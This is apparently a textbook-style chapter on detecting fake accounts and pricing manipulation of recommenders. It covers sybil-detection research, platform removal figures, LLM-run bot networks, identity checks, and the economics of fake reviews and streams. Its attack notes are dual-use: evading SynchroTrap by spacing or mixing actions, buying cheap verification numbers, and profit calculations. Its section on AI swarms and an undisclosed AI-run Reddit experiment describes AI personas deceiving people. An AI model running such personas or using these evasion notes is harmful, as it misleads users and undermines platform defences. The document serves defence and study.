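Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the August 2011 friendship network of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, which had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. Staff inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking and found that all were fake. They also inspected 100 random accounts from each successive group of 50,000. Nearly all of those in the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of those in the lowest 200,000.

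The 90% is an estimate from about 400 inspected accounts, with a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. Of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after user reports, only about 5% were fake. At 350 inspections an hour, the staff would need about 570 hours to find 180,000 fake accounts with SybilRank's list and about 10,300 hours with user reports.

Above the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues attributed the drop to fake accounts with many real users as friends. They estimated the total number of fakes on Tuenti but couldn't publish it, so the share that SybilRank missed is unknown. They also deferred judgment on very new accounts, because real newcomers have few friends too. A new fake account could therefore promote an item before SybilRank scores the account.

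### Real users form communities too

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar methods to find what they have in common. They turned each method's output into a ranking of accounts and tested it on a synthetic network of two communities with 256 accounts each. The rankings differed in detail, but all four methods put the trusted account's community in the top 256 places. A standard algorithm for finding communities detected sybils about as well as the specialized methods.

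Real people also form groups with few outside links, which makes these groups hard to tell apart from groups of sybils. A trusted account in one town may have no more connections to a group of real users in another town than to a group of sybils. On eight real networks, the methods did worse the more strongly the network divided into communities (a correlation of −0.81), and on the most divided ones they did little better than chance. On a network of 514 Facebook users, the methods ranked sybils above real users when the attacker could place links close to the trusted account.

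These results are consistent with the theorems. The main test on the same Facebook network had about 128 sybils and 166 attack edges, or fewer than one sybil per attack edge. SybilLimit's guarantee allows several per attack edge, so the system could accept every sybil without violating it. A guarantee per attack edge is therefore of little use against an attacker who gets at least one real friend for every sybil.

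SybilRank partly addresses the problem by placing seeds in many communities. At Tuenti, an algorithm found 595 communities, and staff checked candidate seeds across them. In Cao and colleagues' simulations, spreading the seeds improved accuracy, but attack edges near a seed still reduced it.

### Fake accounts with real friends

All these methods rely mainly on the assumption that sybils befriend few real users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) tested this on more than 660,000 sybils that the Chinese social network Renren had caught. Most had no links to any other sybil (the paper gives both 70% and 80%). The rest formed about 7,000 separate clusters, and every cluster had more links to real users than between its own members.

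The largest cluster contained 63,541 sybils with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million attack edges, or about 155 per sybil. At SybilLimit's rate of ten sybils per attack edge, this cluster's attack edges alone would let in nearly 100 million sybils, on a network with 120 million users. The cluster seems to have formed by accident. Attackers' software sent requests to popular accounts, some of which were other sybils, and sybils accept almost every request.

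Real users accepted only 26% of friend requests from a sample of 1,000 sybils, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. But sending a request takes almost no effort, and a sybil that sends 600 can still expect about 155 friends. Many sybils used photos of attractive young people and approached users who already had a lot of friends.

The Renren data cover only sybils that the company caught. About 100,000 of them came from a detector that looked for accounts whose friends mostly didn't know one another, so it may have missed sybils in tight clusters. Yang and colleagues also didn't run any of the graph methods on Renren.

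Cao and colleagues reply that fake accounts did form dense groups on Tuenti, where people could join only by invitation and every fake account therefore started with at least one link. They add that SybilRank doesn't need fake accounts to cluster, only to have few links to real users. This answers the finding about clusters but not the more damaging one about attack edges.

### Using likely victims

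Extra attack edges can defeat SybilRank. If Ben and Carla in the made-up network also accept requests from Sybil 1, then after two steps Sybil 1 has a score of 18 and ranks above Ben, Carla and Omar, who each have 15.

Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, respond by predicting which real users are likely to accept fake requests. They train a classifier on facts such as how many friends someone has and how recently they updated their profile. An attacker can disguise a fake account but has little control over how its victims behave, so this classifier is harder to fool than one that looks for fakes directly. Íntegro then reduces the weight of every link that touches a likely victim. If $p_u$ is the estimated probability that user $u$ is a victim, the link between $u$ and $v$ gets the weight

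$$w_{uv} = \min\{1,\; 2\,(1-\max\{p_u, p_v\})\}$$

Trust then spreads in proportion to the weights, and each account's final score is its trust divided by the sum of its weights. An account whose weights add up to less than 1 keeps the remaining share of its trust at each step.

Suppose the classifier gives Ben, Carla and Omar a probability of 0.9 and everyone else a low one. All links to these three now have a weight of 0.2, while the sybils' links to one another keep a weight of 1.

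| Account | One attack edge | Three attack edges | Three, with Íntegro's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36.7 | 30 | 100.8 |
| Ben | 23.3 | 15 | 72 |
| Carla | 23.3 | 15 | 72 |
| Omar | 20.0 | 15 | 72 |
| Sybil 1 | 10.0 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Sybils 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order within each column matters, and Sybil 1 is again below all the real users. In general, Íntegro's guarantee replaces the number of attack edges in SybilRank's bound with the sum of their weights. If the classifier is no better than random guessing, the two bounds are the same. The guarantee still assumes that attack edges are placed at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who seeks out friendly people whom the classifier scores as safe.

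Boshmaf and colleagues tested Íntegro at Tuenti as well. Of the 20,000 accounts Íntegro ranked lowest, 95% were fake, compared with 43% for SybilRank. The 43% is surprisingly low, since nearly all of the 50,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest in the earlier study were fake. Tuenti was already using SybilRank by then, so it may have removed the fakes SybilRank finds most easily. The two studies may also have prepared the data differently.

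*Friend or Faux* (2020) deals with the new accounts that SybilRank left out. Its method, SybilEdge, uses whom a new account tries to befriend and how those people respond. Someone who usually accepts real users and rejects fakes provides more information than someone who accepts everyone. On Facebook's network, SybilEdge achieved an AUROC above 0.9 (0.5 is chance) for new accounts that had sent only a few requests. With that score, an operator may still have to flag many real newcomers to catch most of the fakes. SybilEdge also has no data on a fake user who rates products or plays songs without ever sending a friend request.

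### Limiting votes instead of finding accounts

An operator may not need to know which accounts are fake if it can limit their combined influence. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, by Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, calls this sybil tolerance, as opposed to sybil detection. One example is SumUp, an online voting method that counts every vote from a group of accounts around a trusted one. Votes from outside the group must travel along friendship links to reach it, and each link can carry only one vote. An attacker with 1,000 sybils and ten attack edges could then add at most about ten votes, if all the sybils are outside the group.

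Viswanath and colleagues tested SumUp in 2010 on networks of YouTube users, members of the programmers' site Advogato, and astrophysicists who had written papers together. They added ten sybils with ten attack edges each, and linked many more sybils to those ten. SumUp's accuracy varied widely between the three networks, because on some a sybil ended up inside the trusted group and could pass on many fake votes.

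## Finding fake accounts from behaviour and making identities costly

A fake account with many real friends can evade detection methods that use only friendships, but someone still has to register it, log in and use it. The platform records the email address, phone number and IP address at sign-up, the device behind each login, and the exact time of every follow, like or rating. Outsiders see little beyond public profiles and posts, and rating datasets usually leave out the rest.

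Each signal is weak by itself. Hundreds of students may share a university's IP address, and thousands of fans may follow a singer within an hour of a concert. Platforms therefore look for accounts that repeatedly share an address or act at the same time, or for accounts whose connections look suspicious.

### SynchroTrap

People who run fake accounts save money by controlling many of them from the same machines, and their customers often set deadlines, such as a thousand new followers by Friday. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) argue that both constraints push the accounts to act at about the same time. They built SynchroTrap to find groups of accounts that do this on Facebook and Instagram.

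SynchroTrap reduces each action to an account, a time and an object. The object is the target for likes and follows, and the IP address for logins and photo uploads. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is again the Jaccard index, here the number of matches in a week divided by the two accounts' total actions, with each matching pair counted as one action.

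In this made-up example, four accounts each follow four others on the same day:

| Account | Follows |
|---|---|
| Fake 1 | A at 10:00, B at 10:20, C at 15:00, D at 15:30 |
| Fake 2 | A at 10:30, B at 10:40, C at 15:10, E at 18:00 |
| Fake 3 | B at 11:30, C at 15:20, E at 18:20, F at 20:00 |
| Ana | A at 10:15, C at 21:00, G at 21:05, H at 21:10 |

Fakes 1 and 2 have three matches, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3), or 0.6. Fakes 2 and 3 also score 0.6. Fakes 1 and 3 match only on C and score 0.14, the same as Ana and Fake 1. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. With a threshold of 0.5, Fake 2 connects Fakes 1 and 3, so all three form one cluster that excludes Ana. Facebook kept its real thresholds secret. It ignored small clusters because almost all the accounts in clusters of more than 200 were malicious.

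These are the results for August 2013. Facebook's security team estimated the precision by inspecting random samples.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

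Facebook's other systems had missed at least 70% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found in each category. Some of these accounts ranked in the middle or near the top of SybilRank's list, so they could be detected from their behaviour but not from the friendship graph. It is unknown how many accounts SynchroTrap missed.

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many accounts can act on one target undetected, but with 168 one-hour windows in a week, the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is far too high to be useful. An attacker can evade the system by spacing follows slightly more than an hour apart, so that they never match. This allows only about 165 follows a week for one target, so an order for 10,000 followers would take over a year. An attacker with many customers could work faster by mixing the targets, because two accounts that each follow ten targets and match on only two have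 a similarity of just 0.11.

### Deep Entity Classification

Deep Entity Classification (DEC), which Facebook had used for more than two years by 2021, classifies accounts one at a time. An attacker controls how many friend requests a fake account sends, but not how many its real friends send. DEC therefore uses features of whatever is connected to an account within two steps, including its friends, groups and devices, the IP address it was registered from, and the other accounts from that address (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, *Deep Entity Classification*, 2021).

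For each kind of connection, DEC samples up to 50 neighbours and calculates statistics such as the average age of the friends' accounts or their most common country. This produces more than 20,000 features. DEC leaves out the account's own features because they are easy to change and can mislead the model. One experimental spam detector learned to rely on whether an account posted links. It flagged almost everyone who did, and spammers could evade it by putting the web address in a picture.

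Training on so many features takes more labelled accounts than human reviewers can supply, so DEC learns in two stages:

1. A neural network trains on over 30 million accounts with weak labels, which come from user reports, simple rules (such as sending friend requests too fast) and the signatures of known attacks. Between 90% and 95% of these labels were correct in a check. The network learns to recognize fake, hijacked, spamming and scamming accounts, and condenses the features into 32 numbers.
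2. A small set of decision trees learns from those 32 numbers and 240,000 accounts that human reviewers have labelled.

Xu and colleagues tested DEC on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, half of them abusive. At 95% precision, DEC found 50% of the abusive accounts, while the neural network alone found 22%. A model using the accounts' own behaviour never reached that precision.

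On the live site, precision stayed above 97% for a month. Reviewers checked random samples and found that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without DEC, so DEC was catching about 27% of the abusive accounts that the other systems missed, well below the 50% in the offline test. Abusive accounts are much rarer on the live site than in the offline test. The offline test's cut-off would have given a precision of only about 51% on the live site, so Facebook must have used a stricter one.

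Attackers had previously adapted to new detectors within hours. Xu and colleagues saw no sign of this with DEC.

### What removal counts leave out

*TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarizes the company's own report for April to June 2026. TikTok's US operation removed 14.6 million fake accounts and 781.4 million fake followers, and blocked another 64.8 million spam accounts at sign-up. These numbers were well above the previous ones, and Hutchinson says the increase could be due to either more spam or better detection.

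The number of fake accounts TikTok removes worldwide varies widely from quarter to quarter. The company removed 77 million in the second quarter of 2025 (HapaKenya, *TikTok Q2 2025 report details massive Global content enforcement*, 2025), about 148 million in the fourth (Arab News, *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA*, 2026), and 86 million in the first quarter of 2026.

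Removing more fake accounts doesn't necessarily leave fewer of them on a platform. Meta (2026) reports that Facebook acted against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of fakes among daily users rose from 4% to 5%.

The missing information is how long the accounts survive. If attackers create $\lambda$ accounts a day and each lasts $W$ days on average, the number present at any time is

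$$N = \lambda W$$

Removing 1.1 billion accounts in a quarter means removing about 12 million a day. If each lasts an hour before removal, about half a million of these accounts exist at once, but if each lasts ten days, there are 120 million. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* leaves out sign-ups that the company blocks, so catching an account a minute earlier can lower the reported number of removals.

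The number of banned accounts also doesn't measure reach. Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* ("A million banned bots a day, and no use"), cites a network from Kazakhstan whose six TikTok accounts had almost 493,000 followers. Its operators had taken over pages that were already popular. Antipov would rather know how many people a network reached, how quickly TikTok found it and whether its operators came back.

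Some removed accounts belong to real people. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes users who lost their accounts by mistake and could often appeal only to another AI system. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Those averages aren't specific to fake accounts, so the error rate for fake-account removals could be quite different.

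### Accounts run by language models

Older bot networks were often easy to spot because they posted the same text many times, but language models can write a different message for every account. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. They found them only because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Neither a standard bot detector nor detectors of generated text could reliably distinguish these accounts from human ones. However, the accounts still interacted heavily with one another and promoted the same few websites.

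Language models can help detectors too. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 1,000 labelled accounts and beat earlier bot detectors by up to 9.1%. They also had language models rewrite bots' posts and change whom the bots followed, which lowered existing detectors' performance by up to 29.6%.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich revealed that their AI-run accounts had posted more than 1,000 comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months. The forum's members did not know about the experiment, but Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts.

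Platforms now routinely deal with networks of this kind, though their reports cover only what they caught. Meta (2026) describes removing more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated posts to find victims for gift-card fraud. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Pakistani network that used AI to choose its targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reports that TikTok planned to test detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance and medicine.

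Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect fake accounts to become more capable. They describe groups of AI personas that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary what they write and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. They worry most about false consensus, because people judge what is normal partly by how many seemingly independent voices repeat it. They recommend continuous monitoring for unlikely coordination, simulations of swarms and ways for users to prove they are human.

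One objection is that producing content was never the hard part. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people already have far more misinformation available than they read, so a larger or better-written supply should change little. A swarm also has to win an audience. Meta says it removed one Iranian network, which used "creator" personas and "amplifiers", before the network had built a real following. These are good reasons to doubt that a swarm would automatically persuade people, but they are weaker when the target is a recommender, because likes and clicks contain no text and the accounts can supply the early engagement that gets a post shown to real users. No published measurement shows how much a live AI swarm has changed recommendations or opinions.

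Coordinated accounts still leave traces because they have to support the same targets. But a language model can also make those traces harder to find by giving each account months of varied, plausible activity on other subjects.

### Why free identities hurt newcomers

Removing a fake account achieves little if its owner can open another for free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) argues that this also harms honest newcomers. It models a large community whose members meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. If everyone trusts newcomers, the best strategy is to cheat, change names and cheat again, earning 2 per round instead of 1.

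The community can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established members cheat each newcomer once, and the newcomer has to accept it. Someone who cheats and then changes names gains 1 in this round but loses 2 in the next, because as a newcomer they get −1 instead of 1. Cheating loses more than it gains on average if the chance of playing another round is above 50%. Every honest newcomer also loses 2.

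Friedman and Resnick prove that, when people can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers at first. Recommenders do much the same when they give new accounts little influence. An entry fee would let the community trust newcomers, but it would exclude people who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick also suggest giving each person one free, irreplaceable pseudonym per community.

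### Barriers at entry

Platforms also require accounts they already suspect to pass checks. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) studies the checks Facebook uses, such as CAPTCHAs and phone confirmation, which let wrongly flagged people regain access. Attackers can pass these checks too. Between 5% and 15% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught were caught twice, in some cases after clearing a CAPTCHA or text-message check.

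**Phone checks** rely on phone numbers being scarce. Attackers get around them by renting a number just long enough to receive the verification code. In October 2025, Europol announced the closure of a rental service in Latvia with 40,000 active SIM cards, whose customers had opened more than 49 million accounts. Phone checks also link honest users' accounts to their real identities, and the platform may misuse their numbers. Twitter paid a $150 million penalty in 2022 for using phone numbers it had collected for security to target advertising. Phone checks also shut out people who have no phone of their own.

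A minimum **account age** forces attackers to wait before using new accounts, but waiting takes almost no work. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that it believes someone in Pakistan had mass-produced and stored to age. Attackers can also hijack old accounts. Among the accounts SynchroTrap caught installing malicious apps, reviewers found that only 29% were fake, while attackers controlled another 64% through malware or social engineering. An age rule needs no personal data, but it makes every honest newcomer wait.

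Requiring **payment** limits attackers to the accounts they can open with the money and usable payment cards they have. X tested a $1 annual fee for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines in 2023. Such a fee costs someone who opens 100,000 accounts far more than someone who opens one, but a profitable attacker can pay it or use stolen cards. Payment also doesn't prove who the user is. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. Honest users usually have to reveal their names to a payment company, and people without cards can't join.

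**Government IDs** are scarcer, because states try to issue only one to each person. Attackers use stolen or forged documents, or pay people to verify accounts for them. From 2007, South Korea required large websites to check commenters' identities. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular services there. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear evidence that it had reduced harmful posts. Such rules also endanger dissidents and exclude the hundreds of millions of people who have no official ID.

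**Proof of personhood** tries to make accounts scarce without revealing who owns them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that an issuer give each person at most one credential, for example after checking a passport. In one common design, the user's phone stores a secret $s$ and computes a separate number for each service:

$$n = H(s, \text{service})$$

where $H$ is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The phone proves that $s$ belongs to a valid credential without revealing it. The same person always gets the same $n$ on the same service, so a second account is easy to spot, but two services can't match their users by comparing numbers.

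The issuer still has to make sure nobody enrols twice. The company behind World, formerly Worldcoin, does this by scanning people's irises, so people need access to one of its devices and have to trust how it handles the scans. In 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there.

A credential also cannot show who is using it. Idena, a blockchain network, had all its members solve puzzles at the same time so that nobody could easily take part twice. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found in *Compressed to 0* (2024) that a small group of operators still came to control around 40% of its accounts, largely by paying other people to solve the puzzles. Proof of personhood would still make large attacks harder, because an attacker who wanted 10,000 accounts on one service would need the credentials of 10,000 people.

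## What manipulation costs and what it earns

On most platforms, opening an account takes only an email address and a phone number that can receive a code. An attacker can buy both in bulk, so we can estimate what an attack costs and compare that with what it might earn.

### From SIM card to fake like

The supply chain begins with SIM farms, racks of equipment that hold thousands of SIM cards and receive their text messages. Some farms instead use cheap virtual numbers from business phone services. Verification sellers rent out these numbers for a few minutes at a time. The customer chooses a platform and a country, enters the number on the sign-up form and gets the code from the seller.

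Account sellers do this work themselves and offer finished accounts, some of them aged. Engagement sellers run websites known as panels, where a customer pastes a link and orders, say, 5,000 likes. Some jobs still need people. Sellers on Amazon recruit real shoppers to write reviews, and Michael Smith, an American who made millions from fake music streams, paid people abroad to fill in sign-up forms.

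Phone checks are cheap to pass partly because one SIM card can be used on hundreds of platforms. A $5 card whose number passes 100 checks at $0.10 each would bring in $10. Customers of the Latvian rental service that Europol closed in October 2025 had opened about 1,200 accounts for every active card, but the service had probably replaced many cards over the years, so the average for every card it ever used was probably lower.

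### What accounts and engagement cost

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of phone verification for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The researchers found 17 sellers and ranked them by web traffic. According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, a program collects prices and available stock from a few of the largest sellers, and the index weights each price by stock.

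The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these worldwide averages for July 2024 to July 2025:

| Platform | Price of one phone check |
|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

The "Meta" entry presumably means Facebook, since Instagram is listed separately. Prices also vary by country. They averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID, but only $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. An attacker can usually register accounts in a cheap country and use them in an expensive one. This is harder on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the country code. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15%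 on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, while Facebook and Instagram prices showed no link to elections. The researchers suspect that political campaigns were buying local accounts, but they could not identify the buyers.

These are list prices, and a check can fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which many platforms now block. At a 21% success rate and without refunds, a $0.12 check costs an average of $0.57 per success.

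Fake engagement is even cheaper. In a 2022 test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, €10 bought about 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Prices may have changed since, especially for comments, which language models can now write.

Police have begun to target the hardware. A month before the Latvian raid, the US Secret Service seized over 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards around New York, in an investigation that began with telephone threats against officials. In April 2025 the UK government announced Europe's first ban on SIM farms, but it had not taken effect when the University of Cambridge published its figures that December. Russia banned third-party account registration, and by September 2025 sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers. They still sold numbers from other countries, so a national ban may mostly move the trade elsewhere.

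### When an attack pays

An attack makes money if

$$C_{\text{accounts}} + C_{\text{actions}} + L < \pi\,T$$

The left-hand side adds the cost of the accounts, the cost of their activity, and $L$, the expected loss from removals and penalties. On the right, $\pi$ is the extra profit per period and $T$ is the number of periods the effect lasts.

In a shop with 100,000 users, an attack size of 1% means 1,000 fake accounts, and phone checks at Amazon's average price cost $120. The other figures in this example are made up. The attacker ages the accounts for two months and replaces the fifth of them that the shop removes.

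| Cost | Shop learns from clicks | Shop learns only from purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 phone checks at $0.12 | $120 | $120 |
| Ageing, $0.50 per account per month | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Three purchases per account at $10 | none | $30,000 |
| Replacing 200 accounts | $224 | $6,224 |
| Total | $1,344 | $37,344 |

Suppose the attack puts a product in the top ten for another 2% of users, or 2,000 people, which is roughly what AGAS achieved in offline tests. If 3% of them buy it each month and each sale earns $5, the extra profit is $300 a month. At that rate, the attack on clicks would pay for itself in four and a half months, but the attack on purchases would take more than ten years.

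An attacker with more products to sell can earn much more. If the same accounts could promote ten products equally well, the attacker would earn $3,000 a month. The first attack would then break even in about two weeks and the second in about a year.

Phone checks add little to the cost of an attack at $0.12, but at Japan's price of $4.93 they would raise the cost of the click attack to $7,116, or about two years' profit from one product. However, the shop would have to require Japanese numbers, which would exclude most foreign customers. Learning only from purchases raises the cost further but discards most of the data that honest users provide.

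### The economics of retraining

Frequent retraining makes both fake data and its deletion take effect sooner. For example, an operator might find and delete fake accounts three days after they act, then retrain from scratch on the remaining data.

If the model is retrained monthly and the attacker picks a random day, there is a 10% chance that the model trains on the fake data before the operator deletes it. If it does, the target stays promoted for a month. If the model is retrained daily, the attack nearly always works but lasts about three days. The attacker gets an average of three days' promotion under either schedule.

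The schedules differ more against an attacker who can time the attack. An attacker who acts just before a monthly retraining benefits for a full 30 days, which is worth $300 in the shop example. With daily retraining, the same attack earns $30. An operator who retrains monthly could get much of the same protection by excluding actions less than a week old, but the system would then learn about new products and tastes a week later. But an attacker who needs a result by a certain date, such as someone betting on a chart, benefits from a service that updates quickly.

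With online learning, an attacker may have to keep paying even if the operator never finds the fake accounts, because new honest data gradually undo the damage. In the earlier click-rate example, doubling an item's estimated rate to 6% took one fake click in every 32 views. An item with 100,000 views a day would need about 3,100 fake clicks daily. If clicks cost as much as likes did in 2022, the attacker would pay €3 a day. If the service counted only 7% of the clicks, as YouTube's public counter did in one test, the cost would rise to about €45 a day. Unless real users' reactions keep the item popular, the attack is worth continuing only while the extra daily profit exceeds the daily cost.

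### Fake reviews on Amazon

The best evidence on the returns to manipulation comes from the trade in Amazon reviews. Sellers use private Facebook groups to find people who will buy a product and leave a five-star review in exchange for a refund and sometimes a small payment. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into these groups to record which products had sellers buying reviews, and for how long. They then tracked those products' reviews, prices and sales ranks on Amazon.

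*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) reports that sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. The paper uses a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of other things sellers did at the same time, such as advertising, and finds that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

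A fake review costs the seller less than the refund suggests, because most of the purchase price comes back. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $8 to make, Amazon takes 15%, and the reviewer gets a $6 bonus on top of the refund. The seller receives $21.25 from Amazon and pays out $31 to the reviewer. With the cost of the product, the review costs

$$31 - 21.25 + 8 = \$17.75$$

A genuine sale earns $13.25, so 14 extra sales cover the cost of ten fake reviews. This may explain why sellers buy them even for well-rated products.

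The effect didn't last. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. He et al. conclude that the sellers who buy fake reviews mostly sell low-quality products. These sellers have to keep buying reviews or start again under a new listing.

The study doesn't show how much of the sales effect came from Amazon's algorithms and how much from shoppers who saw a better rating. Each fake review also comes with a purchase by a real person, which looks more like genuine demand in a recommender's data than a bot's click does.

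### Michael Smith's streaming bots

The US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) contains unusually detailed financial accounts of Smith's scheme. The scheme didn't depend on changing recommendations, because streaming services pay royalties for each play.

In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a calculation. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners, for a total of 1,040. Each listener could play 636 songs a day, for a combined 661,440 daily streams. At half a cent per stream, he expected $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

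The fake listeners needed paid subscriptions, and Smith bought family plans because they cost less per person. At the time, a family plan typically cost about $15 a month for six people, or $2.50 each. In February 2024, he said he had generated 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019, which is $0.003 per stream. Even at that rate, a listener playing 636 songs a day would earn $57 a month, about 23 times the subscription price. Smith had as many as 10,000 accounts at times, and prosecutors allege that he moved $1.3 million onto debit cards between about 2020 and 2023 to pay for them. That is consistent with the $2.50 estimate, at which 10,000 subscriptions would cost $300,000 a year.

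Finding enough songs was harder than finding enough accounts. A song with too many plays attracted attention, and in October 2018 a distributor told Smith it would remove his releases after several services reported abuse. From 2018 an AI music company supplied him with thousands of songs a week, so he could keep the number of plays per song low. By June 2019 he reported an income of $110,000 a month, with two partners each receiving 10%.

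On March 19, 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The US Department of Justice announced his 18-month prison sentence on October 6 (*North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had sought closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Smith also agreed to return $8 million, less than the $10 million in the indictment.

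Having to return the money is a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose a scheme costs $2 million to run and earns $8 million, all of which the operator must return if caught. The scheme still makes money on average as long as the chance of being caught is below 75%. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people see little legal risk in fake streaming. Smith's conviction was the first for it in the US, although Danish courts had already imprisoned a man for a similar fraud.

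### Betting on a song

In June 2026, fake streams may have earned money through bets rather than royalties. Kalshi, a US prediction market, let people bet on Spotify's charts. Between June 28 and 29, US streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" rose by nearly 70%, taking it from fourth to first place on the daily chart. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 streams that it attributed to bots. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) reports that Kalshi had by then paid the winners of a market with about $3 million in trading.

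Reports differ on what the bet was. The Next Web's *Spotify pushes back on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) describes it as a bet on the most-streamed song of the month, but Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* describes it as a bet on who would have a number one song in June. The second version makes more sense as a target, because one day at the top would settle it. Half a million extra plays on the second-to-last day would affect a monthly total much less.

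The week before, traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. A contract that costs 2.5 cents and pays a dollar returns 40 times the stake. The Next Web reports a return of about 20 times, which implies a price of 5 cents. At that price, $2,000 of contracts would have paid $40,000, if the trader could have bought that many without pushing the price up.

The same half a million streams were worth little in royalties, about $1,500 at Smith's rate of $0.003 per stream. *The music casino* (España, 2026) gives a much higher figure of $11,000 per million streams, but this is probably a misreading of a Spotify statistic about artists who receive one in every million streams on the service. Faking the streams may have cost even less than they earned, about €56 if they were priced like fake views in 2022. At ten plays per account, it would take 50,000 accounts. If each account played as much as Smith's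 bots did, 790 could do it in a day, but they would be much easier to notice.

Caleb Davies, who raised the alarm and bets on the charts himself, calculated that a jump this large had a one in 77 octillion chance of happening randomly. That number is not very meaningful, because it appears to assume that daily changes follow a normal distribution, and songs sometimes surge for real reasons. Spotify's removal of the streams is better evidence that they were fake. Nobody has shown who bought them, and Gil (2026) notes in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets* that there is no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders. Nothing suggests that Todd or his team was involved.

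Spotify corrected the chart within days and says it pays no royalties on manipulated streams. That would have removed the profit for an ordinary fraudster, but the correction came too late to stop a bettor, who needed the effect to last only until Kalshi settled the bet. Spotify reportedly plans to add checks before it publishes its charts. Kalshi could also wait a week before paying out.

### Who loses, and when platforms gain

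Fake streams mostly take money from other musicians. Services divide a fixed percentage of their revenue among artists in proportion to their streams. Suppose the pool is $1 million a month and real listeners play 190 million songs. If a fraudster adds 10 million streams, those streams make up 5% of the total and earn $50,000. An artist who would have received $1,000 gets $950, while the service still pays out $1 million. Smith's lawyers argued that his scheme didn't really affect artists, which prosecutors disputed. Each artist did lose money, though probably very little.

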